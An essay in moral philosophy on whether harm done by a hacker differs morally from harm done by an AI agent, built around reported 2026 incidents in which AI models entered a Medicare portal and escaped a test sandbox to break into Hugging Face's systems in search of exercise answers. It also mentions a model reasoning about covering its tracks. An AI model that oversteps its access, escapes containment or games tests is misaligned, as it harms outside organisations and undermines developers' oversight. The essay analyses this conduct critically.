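# Harm by a person and harm by an autonomous machine: intention, control, agency and the moral difference

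## A hacker's break-in and an AI agent's break-in

Two people who do the same damage can deserve very different judgements. Ethics and law have long distinguished someone who burns down a neighbour's barn out of spite from someone who burns it down by accidentally knocking over a lantern. Software that acts with little supervision complicates this distinction. An AI agent is software that chooses and takes steps toward a goal, usually one that a person has set. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without being told to. Many people judge such a break-in differently from one by a human hacker. What exactly they think is different, and whether they are right to judge it differently, are questions for moral philosophy, and psychologists have begun to run experiments on them.

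In one hypothetical case, a man with a grudge against a government agency breaks into its health statistics website to do damage, and reads files that the agency keeps from the public. In a second case, an AI agent is trying to answer a harmless research question. The same website denies it access, but it gets in anyway and reads the same files. The clean-up costs the agency the same amount in both cases. The second case is close to something that happened in Australia in June 2026.

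### The break-ins of 2026

According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. After having trouble finding the figures, the model exceeded its permissions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records, and the portal is separate from the systems that hold individual claims. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, likened the entry to scaling a fence and called its impact "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the agent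 "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

The better-known break-in came about three weeks later. Over 11–13 July, by the dates in The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI was testing its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a stronger unreleased one on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. This time the assignment was to hack, but only inside a test environment that OpenAI meant to keep isolated, and the company had loosened the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. The models escaped that environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the exercises. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, described the damage known in late July as limited: the models had reached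 several credentials and a small set of internal datasets, and Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

Other developers then disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" had let a model reach the internet, where it hacked another company, and Google reported something similar. According to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, the companies presented all of this as an inadvertent result of testing. In a test of OpenAI models by the security firm Irregular, a model attacked a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving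 OpenAI models*, classes this as an accidental cyberattack. A person who did the same would plead a mistake about the facts, which is a different excuse from not having expected the result.

It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, because these runs tested hacking ability and the Institute had set up some tasks wrongly, so that the agents could not finish them in the expected way. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents by the time its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary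 committee in October.

Headline writers called the agents "rogue", and many experts objected. Several of their objections appear in Scimex's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* (2026), a collection of Australian academics' comments on the Hugging Face case. Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, thought readers would take the word to mean that the system had developed its own motive, when it had only pursued an assigned task further than anyone wanted. David Parry of Murdoch University compared the agent to a robot vacuum cleaner that runs over dog mess and spreads it across the kitchen floor. Other contributors were more concerned that the word could excuse the company. Raffaele Ciriello, who works on information systems at Sydney, argued that "rogue" makes an organisational failure sound like science fiction, and Nishan Mills of La Trobe University warned that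 it could become a way to shift responsibility away from the institutions that build and test these systems.

These two complaints are separate, and someone could accept one without the other. If an agent acted without malice and its makers could not have stopped it, the word would be wrong about the machine but would not unfairly excuse anyone.

The experts also disagree about whether the agent did what OpenAI had told it to do. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it did: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied in effect that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. He would keep the word "rogue" for behaviour that strays very far from what the developers intended, and does not mean it to imply malice.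 The two men differ over what an instruction includes. An employer who sends a clerk to find a figure does not need to forbid burglary, because any clerk knows it is forbidden. Hobbhahn is right if an assignment includes the limits that everyone takes for granted, but Woodward's reading fits better if an assignment to software includes only what somebody wrote down. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig takes a view close to Woodward's in Live Science, where he describes much of what looks like autonomy as agents "filling in the blanks we leave for them".

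Of the two OpenAI cases, the Hugging Face break-in was also much easier to foresee. The models there had been instructed to do hacking exercises, and they hacked a target outside the test. The Medicare agent had been given a question about skin medicines.

### Four cases

The man with the grudge and the research agent differ in two ways. He is human and the agent is a machine, and he meant harm, whereas no human meant harm in the agent's case. Anyone who finds his break-in worse can't tell from this pair alone which difference explains their judgment. To separate the two differences, we need two more cases, one in which a person does harm that nobody foresaw and one in which somebody uses an AI system to do harm on purpose.

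Most of the combinations have real examples. MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription service, lost the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people to what the broadcaster SBS reported as a "malicious third-party actor". The standard example of a person causing unforeseen harm on a computer network is the Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that spread much further than he had expected. Kwon told the committee that people can use AI agents "in an accidental way, which is what happened here", and that others might do the same things intentionally.

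| Case | Who or what carries out the break-in | Does any human mean harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's deliberate harm | A person | Yes | The theft of MediSecure's data |
| A person's unforeseen harm | A person | No | The Morris worm |
| An AI system used deliberately to harm | An AI system, on a person's orders | Yes | A thief who sends an agent to steal health records |
| An AI system's unforeseen harm | An AI system | No | The Medicare portal; Hugging Face |

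Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate the blame in each case out of ten. They give 9 to the person who does deliberate harm, 4 to the person whose harm was unforeseen, 9 where somebody uses an AI system to do harm and 2 where an AI system does harm that nobody foresaw. The gap between the hacker and the research agent is then 7 points, and there are two ways to divide it up:

- Remove the intention first, then change the actor: 9 − 4 = 5 points for intention, and 4 − 2 = 2 points for the actor.
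- Change the actor first, then remove the intention: 9 − 9 = 0 points for the actor, and 9 − 2 = 7 points for intention.

Both sums are correct. They disagree because, with these numbers, whether a person or a machine acted matters only when nobody meant harm. Statisticians call this an interaction. When there is an interaction, the question "how much of the difference is due to its being a machine?" has no single answer. Finding out whether there is an interaction requires judgements on all four cases.

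The real incidents are a poor substitute for matched cases because they also differ in size. Thieves took the records of about half of Australia's population from MediSecure, which later went into administration, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). As far as anyone has found, the Medicare agent opened no patient's record. Someone who judges the MediSecure theft more harshly may simply be responding to the number of victims. The number of people who might have to answer for the harm also varies. A lone hacker is usually the only one, but responsibility for an AI agent's break-in might also fall on the people who trained it, set the task or ran the test. A rating of "blame" therefore means little unless the person giving it specifies who is being blamed.

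The table is also coarse because its third column allows only "yes" or "no", while people often act without meaning harm but with some idea that it might happen.

### Harm, wrong and the states of mind between

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, whatever the cause, so even a storm can harm people. A wrong is the breach of a duty, usually a duty to the person who suffers the harm. Harm often occurs without a wrong, as when a shop loses its customers to a better shop. A wrong can also occur without harm. A stranger who lets himself into a house, looks around and leaves everything in place has wronged the owner but perhaps set back no other interest of hers.

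Similarly, a person can cause a harm without being blameworthy for it. Causation concerns how the harm came about, but whether blame is a fitting response depends on what the person knew, what they aimed at and what they could have done instead. A driver who has a stroke without warning and crashes has caused the crash but does not deserve blame for it.

An agent intends a harm if it aims at that harm, either as an end or as a means to something else. The man with the grudge intends the intrusion as a means and the agency's trouble as an end. If he also unintentionally slows the website for other users, the slowness is a side effect, whether or not he foresaw it. The staff at OpenAI intended the entry into the Medicare portal neither as an end nor as a means. For the AI agent, the entry looks very much like a means to an answer about skin medicines, if such a system can aim at anything in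 the relevant sense, which is disputed.

It matters whether a result was unforeseen, meaning that nobody expected it, or unforeseeable, meaning that a careful person could not have expected it. Parry was struck that experts had failed to predict what happened at Hugging Face. In the same collection, Mihai Lazarescu of Curtin University called the outcome predictable for anyone who understood the difficulties of cybersecurity. Both can be right, since people do fail to predict predictable things. OpenAI's statement about the Medicare portal, that its models took actions the company "did not intend", is weaker than a claim that those actions were unforeseen or unforeseeable, because a company can fully expect something it does not intend.

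Recklessness and negligence both lie in this middle ground. Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm, while negligence is failing to notice or guard against a risk that a careful person would have noticed or guarded against. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, gave the Los Angeles Times the example of a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not intending what the tiger does but knowing it could happen. That owner is reckless, whereas one who never thought about the lock would be negligent. OpenAI said in its technical report that it had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Missing a sign points to negligence, but if OpenAI saw the signs, understood the risk and carried on, its fault would be closer to recklessness.

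### Five questions about a moral difference

The claim that the agent's break-in is "morally different" from the hacker's could be about how bad the outcome is, whether the act was wrong, who is to blame, what the victim can complain of, or who must repair the damage. Two people may therefore agree with the claim even though one thinks nobody at OpenAI did anything wrong and the other thinks OpenAI behaved badly, but less badly than a thief.

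The two invented break-ins have the same outcome by stipulation. In real cases, malice tends to make outcomes worse. A thief can sell what he reads, and it is unpleasant to learn that somebody wishes you ill. These harms are real, but they vary from case to case, and the hacker still seems to have done something worse if we imagine the case without them. Even basic facts about an outcome can take time to establish. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* shows that officials rated the impact "low" in September, after an email from OpenAI had reported no evidence of access to credentials. OpenAI later listed credentials among the things the model had reached.

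It is harder to say whether the act was wrong, because it is not obvious whose act to look at. The hacker breaches a duty to stay out, and would breach it even if he took nothing. The AI agent could breach such a duty only if it were a moral agent, meaning one that can have moral duties and be open to blame for breaching them. If it isn't, people may still have done wrong earlier, by running a powerful system without enough containment. That is a different wrong from trespass, and it would have been a wrong, or at least a fault, even if nothing had got out.

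Blame has so far gone mostly to the developer. US state attorneys general (2026) accused OpenAI of running its model "without reasonable controls or oversight". Jacqueline Boaks, an ethicist at Curtin University, objected in Scimex to describing the Hugging Face incident as the work of an autonomous system, because this plays down how much control OpenAI had. Anthropic's spokesperson instead told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "the field needs stronger, shared standards" for test environments. That may well be true, though a company with its own incident to explain would be likely to say so. None of this settles how much blame anyone deserves, because people can breach a duty and have a good excuse.

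A victim's complaint is different from the blame that outsiders assign. A hacker's victim can tell him, "you set out to hurt me". The Australian government could not say that to OpenAI, but it could say something like "you let this happen to us in the course of your research". Albanese was also aggrieved that OpenAI had told nobody in his government until 10 September, almost three months after the entry. The delay was entirely a human decision. Kwon told the committee that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and conceded that it should have spoken up much sooner. So part of Australia's complaint would stand even if the agent's behaviour in June had been wholly unforeseeable.

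A duty to repair harm requires even less fault. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's famous example, a hiker in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Almost everyone thinks that he did nothing wrong but still owes the owner for the furniture. A company whose agent breaks in somewhere might likewise owe compensation without deserving blame. Vanessa Teague, a cybersecurity researcher, noticed that OpenAI's first post on Hugging Face contained no apology or offer to pay for damages, and she wondered whether the company had failed to think of accountability or was afraid of it. OpenAI's September post to Australians, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), did include an apology, which normally admits fault. The company also pledged technical support to the agencies that its models had entered, which need not imply fault.

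## What intending a harm adds to causing it

The obvious reason to blame the man with the grudge is that he intended to cause trouble, while nobody at OpenAI did. How much this matters depends on what counts as intending something, because anyone who breaks into a computer intends to do some things and nearly always causes others that he doesn't intend.

### Acting for a reason

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intention, a person can intend to do something next week, do something intentionally now, and do one thing with the further intention of bringing about another. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), connected these uses through the question "Why?". On her account, an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the agent "Why are you doing that?" and to expect a reason. If the agent replies "I didn't know I was doing it", the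 question doesn't apply, and the action isn't intentional under that description. "No particular reason" is sometimes an acceptable answer, but Anscombe thought there would be no intentional action if it were the only answer anyone ever gave.

The words "so described" matter because a single action has many descriptions. Anscombe's example is a man pumping water into the tank of a house. He is moving his arm, working the pump, making it click, filling the tank and, because somebody has poisoned the source, poisoning the people inside. If he is part of the plot, each answer to "Why?" leads to the next: he moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the household. Michael Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, points out that this order reverses the man's own reasoning, which starts from the deaths and works back to moving his arm. The poisoning is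 his end, the steps toward it are his means, and the clicking is a side effect.

Now suppose he knows about the poison but has no part in the plot, and pumps because somebody pays him to. Anscombe held that he fills the tank intentionally but does not poison the household intentionally. We can still condemn him for knowingly helping to kill people for a wage, without claiming that he aimed at their deaths.

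Someone who does one thing to bring about another can't accept "if you do this, that won't happen" and keep his intention. This gives us a test of what he aims at. A man who breaks into a website to embarrass its owners has to change his plan once he is convinced that the break-in won't embarrass them. If he only expected them to be embarrassed, he can go ahead as planned. Thompson describes Anscombe's related contrast between a shopper's list and the list a detective makes while following the shopper. When the list and the basket disagree, the shopper changes the contents of the basket, and the detective corrects the list. Intention works like the shopper's list and foresight like the detective's, so somebody who intends a harm and sees it failing to happen will try something else, whereas somebody who merely foresaw it will conclude that his prediction was wrong.

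Ordinary usage is looser. In *Intention and Permissibility*, a 2000 symposium with Jonathan Dancy, T. M. Scanlon distinguishes a wide sense, in which people do intentionally whatever they are aware of doing, from a narrow sense, in which they intend only what they took to count in favour of acting. The man who is paid to work the pump poisons the household intentionally only in the wide sense. Only the narrow sense separates ends and means from side effects, and people may not apply even this sense neutrally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, research by Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

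### Four intruders in one hospital

Suppose four people break into the same hospital's computers on different days. A vandal wipes the appointment book because he enjoys the thought of the chaos. A thief copies patients' records to sell. A curious trespasser breaks in to see whether she can, looks around and leaves. A borrower wants free computing power for his own project, and the program he installs unexpectedly shuts down the whole network. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, and a patient dies.

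| Intruder | End | Means | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal | Chaos at the hospital | Entering; wiping the appointment book | Worry for patients' families |
| Thief | Money | Entering; copying and selling records | Patients' distress and exposure to fraud |
| Curious trespasser | Learning whether she can get in | Entering | The cost of checking what she touched |
| Borrower | Free computing power | Entering; running his program | The shutdown and the death |

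All four intend to enter without permission, but only the vandal wants harm as an end. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that people ordinarily use "malice" to mean desiring harm to another person for its own sake. The thief would be just as happy if his buyers never used the records and the patients never found out. If he instead locked the records and demanded a ransom, the hospital's distress would become one of his means, because a hospital that could manage without its records would have no reason to pay.

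The borrower did by far the most damage and intended none of it. But he did intend the entry, which wronged the hospital before his program did anything. The law can give that intention a good deal of weight. In 1991 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, the student who wrote the Morris worm. The court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he meant to get into other people's computers without authority, but not that he meant to damage them.

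This makes Morris and the borrower less like the AI developers than they first appear. Both men chose to enter other people's systems and were then surprised by the consequences, whereas OpenAI's staff intended no entry at all. The staff are closer to the employer whose clerk commits a burglary while looking for a figure, though that comparison assumes the AI agent is enough like a clerk.

### The argument from attitude

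Why should the hospital care whether an intruder meant to hurt it, if the repair bill is the same? One common answer appeals to what the intruder's conduct shows about his view of the people he affects:

1. What one person does to another can express an attitude toward that person, such as goodwill, indifference or contempt.
2. People owe each other some basic degree of regard.
3. Someone who aims at another person's harm, without a justification that the other could accept, expresses contempt or disregard for that person.
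4. Contempt or disregard of this kind gives the other person a complaint over and above any damage.
5. So the victim of an intended harm has a complaint that she would not have if the same harm had come about by pure accident.

The first two premises owe most to Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). Strawson asked whether blame would still make sense if prior causes fixed every event, and he thought philosophers on both sides of that question had forgotten what blame is like for the people involved. He observed that if someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had wanted to injure me, but I will resent him only if he wanted to injure me. Similarly, we feel grateful to people who meant to help us, and much less so to those who helped us by accident. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness "reactive attitudes", and held that they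 rest on a demand for goodwill that we make of nearly everyone we deal with.

Holmes made a similar point when he explained why vengeance in early law hardly extended beyond intentional injuries: "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." The remark proves less than it seems to, because the dog may only have learned that people who kick tend to kick again. The victim of a spiteful hacker has the same reason to worry, and that worry is just more harm. Premise 4 requires a complaint that the victim would still have if the hacker died the next morning.

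In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), which she wrote with Jeffrie Murphy, and in later essays, Jean Hampton argued that a wrongful act implies, roughly, that the victim's worth is too low for her interests to stand in the wrongdoer's way. This is false, because bad treatment doesn't lower anyone's worth. It is still an insult, and the victim has reason to want somebody to reject it publicly. On Hampton's view, this is part of what punishment is for. Compensation makes up for the harm but not the insult, which would explain why a burglar who posts the money back with interest hasn't put everything right.

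Premise 3 is harder to defend. It needs its clause about justification, because a dentist who probes for the sore tooth hurts her patient on purpose but shows him no contempt. Even with that clause, it fits the vandal better than the thief, who doesn't aim at the patients' distress and may never think about them. If the patients have a complaint about his attitude, it is that anyone who cared could have foreseen their distress, and it made no difference to him. Strawson would probably have accepted this, since he placed "contemptuous disregard" beside the malevolent wish in his example of the trodden hand. But then indifference can be grounds for the complaint without any intention to harm, and people who run a risky test can be indifferent too. Aiming at harm may express a worse attitude, since the vandal would be disappointed if nobody suffered, but indifference also fails to show people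 the regard they are due.

On Strawson's account of excuses, a person who didn't intend a harm can still be a full member of the moral community. When we say "he didn't mean to" or "he hadn't realised", we claim only that this injury was consistent with proper regard for the victim. Pleas like "he's only a child" suggest instead that he isn't a suitable target of resentment in the first place. They invite what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we think about how to manage, treat or train someone, and can't really quarrel with him even if we fight him.

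The borrower will say that he didn't realise his program could bring down the network. That may be true, but it only partly excuses him, because his entry already showed little respect for the hospital's right to keep him out. "It was only a software agent" sounds more like the excuse people make for a child, although a child will normally grow into someone we can fairly resent. Whether we could ever fairly resent an AI agent depends on whether it can have intentions and attitudes at all.

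### The doctrine of double effect

The argument from attitude concerns what the victim can complain of. A much older line of thought, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence, makes intention relevant to whether an act is permissible. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a traditional formulation by Joseph Mangan with four conditions:

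- The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means by which the agent produces the good one.
- There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The standard illustration is a pair of bomber pilots fighting in a just war. The terror bomber kills civilians so that their frightened government will surrender. The tactical bomber attacks a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians who live nearby. Both expect to kill the same number of civilians and to contribute equally to victory. Many people still think that only the tactical bomber may go ahead. The doctrine's explanation is that his plan would work even if no one died.

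The same contrast can arise in computer security. Suppose an engineer cuts off a hospital's network to stop a virus from reaching fifty other hospitals, knowing that some operations will be delayed. A second engineer cuts off a network in the same situation so that the delayed operations will cause a scandal and force the government to pay for better security. Both have good ends, and we can assume that each would protect the same number of patients. According to the doctrine, the second engineer's act is much harder to justify because she needs the patients to suffer.

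The doctrine does not excuse every unintended harm, though people sometimes think it does. A doctor who gave a lethal dose of morphine for the pain of kidney stones could not defend himself by saying that he only foresaw the death, because relieving that pain is far too small a benefit to justify a death. Michael Walzer added that people who cause harm as a side effect must also try to reduce it, even if that means accepting more risk or less benefit.

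A well-known difficulty is deciding what counts as part of an agent's means. Jonathan Bennett suggested that the terror bomber strictly needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. The thief could likewise say that he needs only copies of the records, not anyone's loss of privacy. McMahan (1994) observes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the doctrine permits practically anything if people may describe their means this narrowly.

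Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the problem by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to serve his purpose, and whether that involvement in fact harms them. He called this direct agency, and it does not require the agent to want the harm. The terror bomber deliberately involves civilians in an explosion that harms them, so his agency is direct even if he only needs them to look dead. The tactical bomber has no use for the civilians near the factory he is bombing, so his agency toward them is indirect. Quinn argued that harm through direct agency is harder to justify because the agent also presumes, offensively, that other people are available for his purposes. Such harm can still be permissible, but it needs a larger benefit to outweigh it.

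Quinn's version leads to more interesting results for the four intruders than the traditional one. The thief deliberately uses the patients through their records, so his agency toward them is direct even though he doesn't care whether they suffer. The borrower deliberately uses the hospital's equipment, so his agency toward the hospital is direct, but he never means to involve the patient who dies.

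Quinn's revision has its own difficulty with the soldier who throws himself on a grenade. Defenders of double effect have long said that he intends only to shield his comrades. On Quinn's view he is using himself directly, so if his act is permissible, something other than the indirectness of the harm must explain why. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), by Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, nevertheless bases its defence of the doctrine on Quinn's distinction.

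### Thomson and Scanlon's objection

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought the whole doctrine rested on a confusion. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009) quotes a passage in which she imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military target next to a children's hospital. On the doctrine, the answer depends on what he would intend. Thomson found it absurd that he should decide by "looking inward for the intention with which he would be dropping" the bombs, when the answer depends on the target, the children and the state of the war. Holton describes the underlying idea as looking outward, to the action and its consequences, rather than inward.

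Thomson also had a medical case, which Cavanaugh (2016) discusses at length in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*. A dying patient in terrible pain begs for a drug that will relieve the pain and also kill him. The only doctor available hates him and would give the injection as revenge. Thomson said that the doctor's motive shows something bad about her but does not make the injection impermissible, since otherwise the patient would have to go on suffering because his doctor is a nasty person. Similarly, suppose a hospital hires a security tester to attack its systems, and he takes the job because he would love to see the hospital's manager embarrassed. His motive is ugly, but if he does exactly what the contract allows, it is hard to see that he does anything impermissible.

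Scanlon agreed with most of this and tried to explain why the doctrine had seemed so plausible. Moral principles identify the considerations that count for and against an act. Someone who breaks a promise to make money has reasoned badly, and we might criticise him for putting profit first, but his act is wrong because he had promised. Likewise, terror bombing is wrong because killing civilians is not a military objective that could justify deadly force, even if the killing would shorten the war. The flaw in the terror bomber's reasoning is that he treated frightening the public as a justification. Scanlon thought the doctrine had seemed plausible because people mistook this flaw for what makes the act wrong.

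Scanlon accepted that intentions sometimes matter to permissibility. In one of his examples, a man pours out his troubles to a friend who is secretly planning to turn them into a comic novel. The friend ought to stop him, because it is wrong to let him keep talking under a false impression that he would never have agreed to. The friend's intention matters only because it makes the impression false. In his later book *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon gave intention a larger role outside permissibility. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010) and *Thomas M. Scanlon’s Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Wołk 2025) both explain that he there treats an act's permissibility, its meaning and the blame it deserves as separate matters. On this view, an agent's reasons can change what his act means for his relations with other people even when they don't affect whether it was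 permissible.

On this view, all four hospital intruders act impermissibly for much the same reason. The hospital is entitled to keep them out, and none of them has a good enough reason to go in. The vandal's spite makes him more blameworthy and gives the hospital more to resent, but his entry would have been impermissible even without it.

### What defenders of double effect reply

McMahan answers that nobody needs to examine his own intentions to work out what is permissible. A conscientious pilot usually settles on an intention after he has decided what he may do. The terror bomber already has a reason for dropping his bombs, so he can ask whether he may drop them for that reason, and defenders of the doctrine can tell him that he may not. This removes much of the oddity in Thomson's conversation with the pilot, although she could reply that there was already a reason not to kill the children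 and that mentioning his intention adds nothing to it.

Quinn suggested that people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against foreseen harm. Frances Kamm denied this because the terror bomber's intention doesn't itself affect his victims. McMahan argues that the same reasoning would imply that some killings violate no right when they seem to. Suppose a bystander could save an innocent man from a murderer only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of the bystander's own bones. The injury would be serious enough that he is permitted to let the man die. He then realises that the man's organs could save several patients and that the murderer might damage them, so he shoots the man himself. The man would have died at the same moment anyway, so the shot left him no worse off, but it still seems to violate his right not to be killed. Kamm and Thomson both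 accept that killing and letting die can differ morally, so they already accept that an agent's role can matter even when it makes no difference to the victim's fate. It is then unclear why the agent's intention couldn't matter in the same way.

This seems to me a good reply to Kamm. It removes one reason to deny that intention matters, but it doesn't show that intention does matter.

The remaining replies try to explain what the doctrine is about. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that Thomson misread it. He restates it using a distinction between types of act and particular performances, so that permissibility no longer depends on facts about one agent's character. Ralph Wedgwood challenged Scanlon directly in *Scanlon on double effect* (2011). In *Defending Double Effect* (2011), he presented the doctrine as a claim about the strength of reasons.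 On his account, a bad effect normally counts more heavily against an act when the agent intends it, because he is then more fully involved, as an agent, in bringing it about. Lawrence Masek's *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* makes the related claim that people stand in a closer relation to the effects they intend than to those they only foresee. The shopper's list gives this some support, since somebody who intends a harm acts to bring it about and changes what he is doing if it seems likely to fail. Scanlon could accept that description and still say that it is a reason to think worse of the person.

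Cavanaugh responds differently to the case of the vengeful doctor. Relieving pain is part of a doctor's job, so a doctor who has replaced that aim with a murderous one has put herself in a position where whatever she does is wrong. That may be a fair account of how she got into that position, but it does little to help the patient, who still needs the injection.

In 2009 McMahan judged that double effect had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers, though it had been the consensus until about forty years earlier. Philippa Foot moved the other way. Her 1967 paper, which introduced the trolley problem, argued against the doctrine, but in 1985 she wrote that she had been wrong to call the distinction irrelevant. The dispute makes little practical difference in the case of an ordinary hacker, since both sides think that he acts wrongly and that malice makes him more blameworthy.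 It matters more for people who cause harm while doing something worthwhile.

### When nobody intended the harm

On the argument from attitude, Hugging Face can't complain that anyone at OpenAI set out to hurt it. It may still complain of disregard if the people running the July test saw a danger to outsiders and gave it too little weight. If they had taken every precaution a careful person would, this complaint would fail, although OpenAI might still owe compensation. Plain carelessness is harder to classify. A man who forgets his friend's nut allergy may have shown how little he thinks about her, or he may just have been tired. A missed warning sign at a company can be explained in the same two ways.

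Double effect removes only one objection to an unintended harm. The people responsible still need a serious enough reason for what they did, and they still have to limit the harm. The doctrine is designed for harms that an agent foresees, so applying it to a harm that nobody expected means weighing the risk beforehand instead of the damage afterwards. Under Quinn's version, OpenAI's agency toward Hugging Face would also count as indirect, because nobody had planned to use Hugging Face's live systems. The verdict would be different for a company that deliberately released its agents onto strangers' websites to see how the owners coped, because it would be using the owners for its research, even if it sincerely hoped that none of them would come to harm.

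For Thomson and Scanlon, the absence of a harmful intention does not help to make a test permissible. Permissibility depends on how likely the models were to escape, how much damage they could do, what better containment would have required and how valuable the results were. If these factors weighed against the test, it was wrong to run it, even if everyone meant well. A manager's private hope that the models would embarrass a rival would not have made an otherwise permissible test impermissible, though the rival would have good reason to resent the manager for it.

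## Whether an AI system can act and intend

An AI agent can have ends and means only if it can aim at something, and computer scientists call such systems agents without settling whether they can. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from their field and draw four properties from them: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (the power to change things), goal complexity (how complex the system's goals can be), and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). An AI agent in this sense needs no mental states like ours; in their example, a robot finds its way around a room without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

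Even this modest notion of agency helps explain the break-ins. On their account, a constraint makes a goal more complex ("achieve X without letting Y happen"). Finding the spending figures without entering forbidden systems is therefore harder than just finding them, and an agent that is very good at the easier goal can be poor at the harder one. They also point out that the same model can have very different powers in different surroundings. The models in the July test became more dangerous by getting out of a closed environment, without having to become cleverer.

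Whether the Medicare agent intended to get into the portal depends on what an intention is, and the philosophers Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and Michael Bratman gave three different answers to that question.

### Causes, predictions and plans

Davidson held that reasons are causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, his early view was that people act intentionally when a desire and a belief cause what they do and also make sense of it from their own point of view. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants to read and believes the switch will light the room. Davidson insisted on causation because people often have several reasons for an act and do it for only one of them. A clerk might have two reasons to walk to the archive, wanting a figure from the files and wanting some exercise. If only the wish for exercise made him go, the figure wasn't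 his reason for going. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* treats this argument for causation as central to Davidson's view.

The desire and belief also have to cause the act in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who realises he could save himself by letting go of the rope holding his companion. The thought upsets him so much that his grip fails. His desire to live and his belief about the rope cause the fall, but he doesn't drop his companion intentionally.

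On this account, the Medicare agent intended to enter only if it had something that worked as a desire for the figures and something that worked as a belief that the portal held them, and the two together produced the entry in the ordinary way. The closest thing to an AI agent's stated reasons is the reasoning it writes down as it works. In the Hugging Face case, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found agents that recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway, although the investigators had to rely for much of the reading on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. Davidson would ask whether this reasoning caused the agents to act. People sometimes sincerely give reasons that aren't why they acted, and a model's written reasoning might likewise accompany its choice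 without producing it.

Evidence from inside the model would be better. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a test at Anthropic in which a model came across the answers to its own exam. Anthropic was trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the output was about how the model could cover its tracks. None of this appeared in the model's visible reasoning. If the translation was accurate, the model contained something like a belief that it was breaking the rules, and it went ahead anyway. But the translation could be wrong, and one case is weak evidence about other models.

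Davidson thought that only human beings have the attitudes that intentional action requires, because he thought those attitudes require competence in a language. This requirement rules out dogs, but it no longer easily rules out machines, since language models use words fluently. It may still rule them out if competence in a language takes more than using it well.

On Dennett's view, it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and goals to something when doing so lets us predict what it will do, whatever is inside it. Suppose we treat the Medicare agent as wanting the spending figures. We can then predict that it will try another route if the portal blocks it, and that it will leave the portal alone if the figures turn up in a published report. We could not realistically work out either prediction from the billions of numbers that make up the model. We gain nothing by supposing that the robot vacuum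 cleaner Parry compared the agent to wants a clean floor, because a few rules about turning at walls predict its path just as well.

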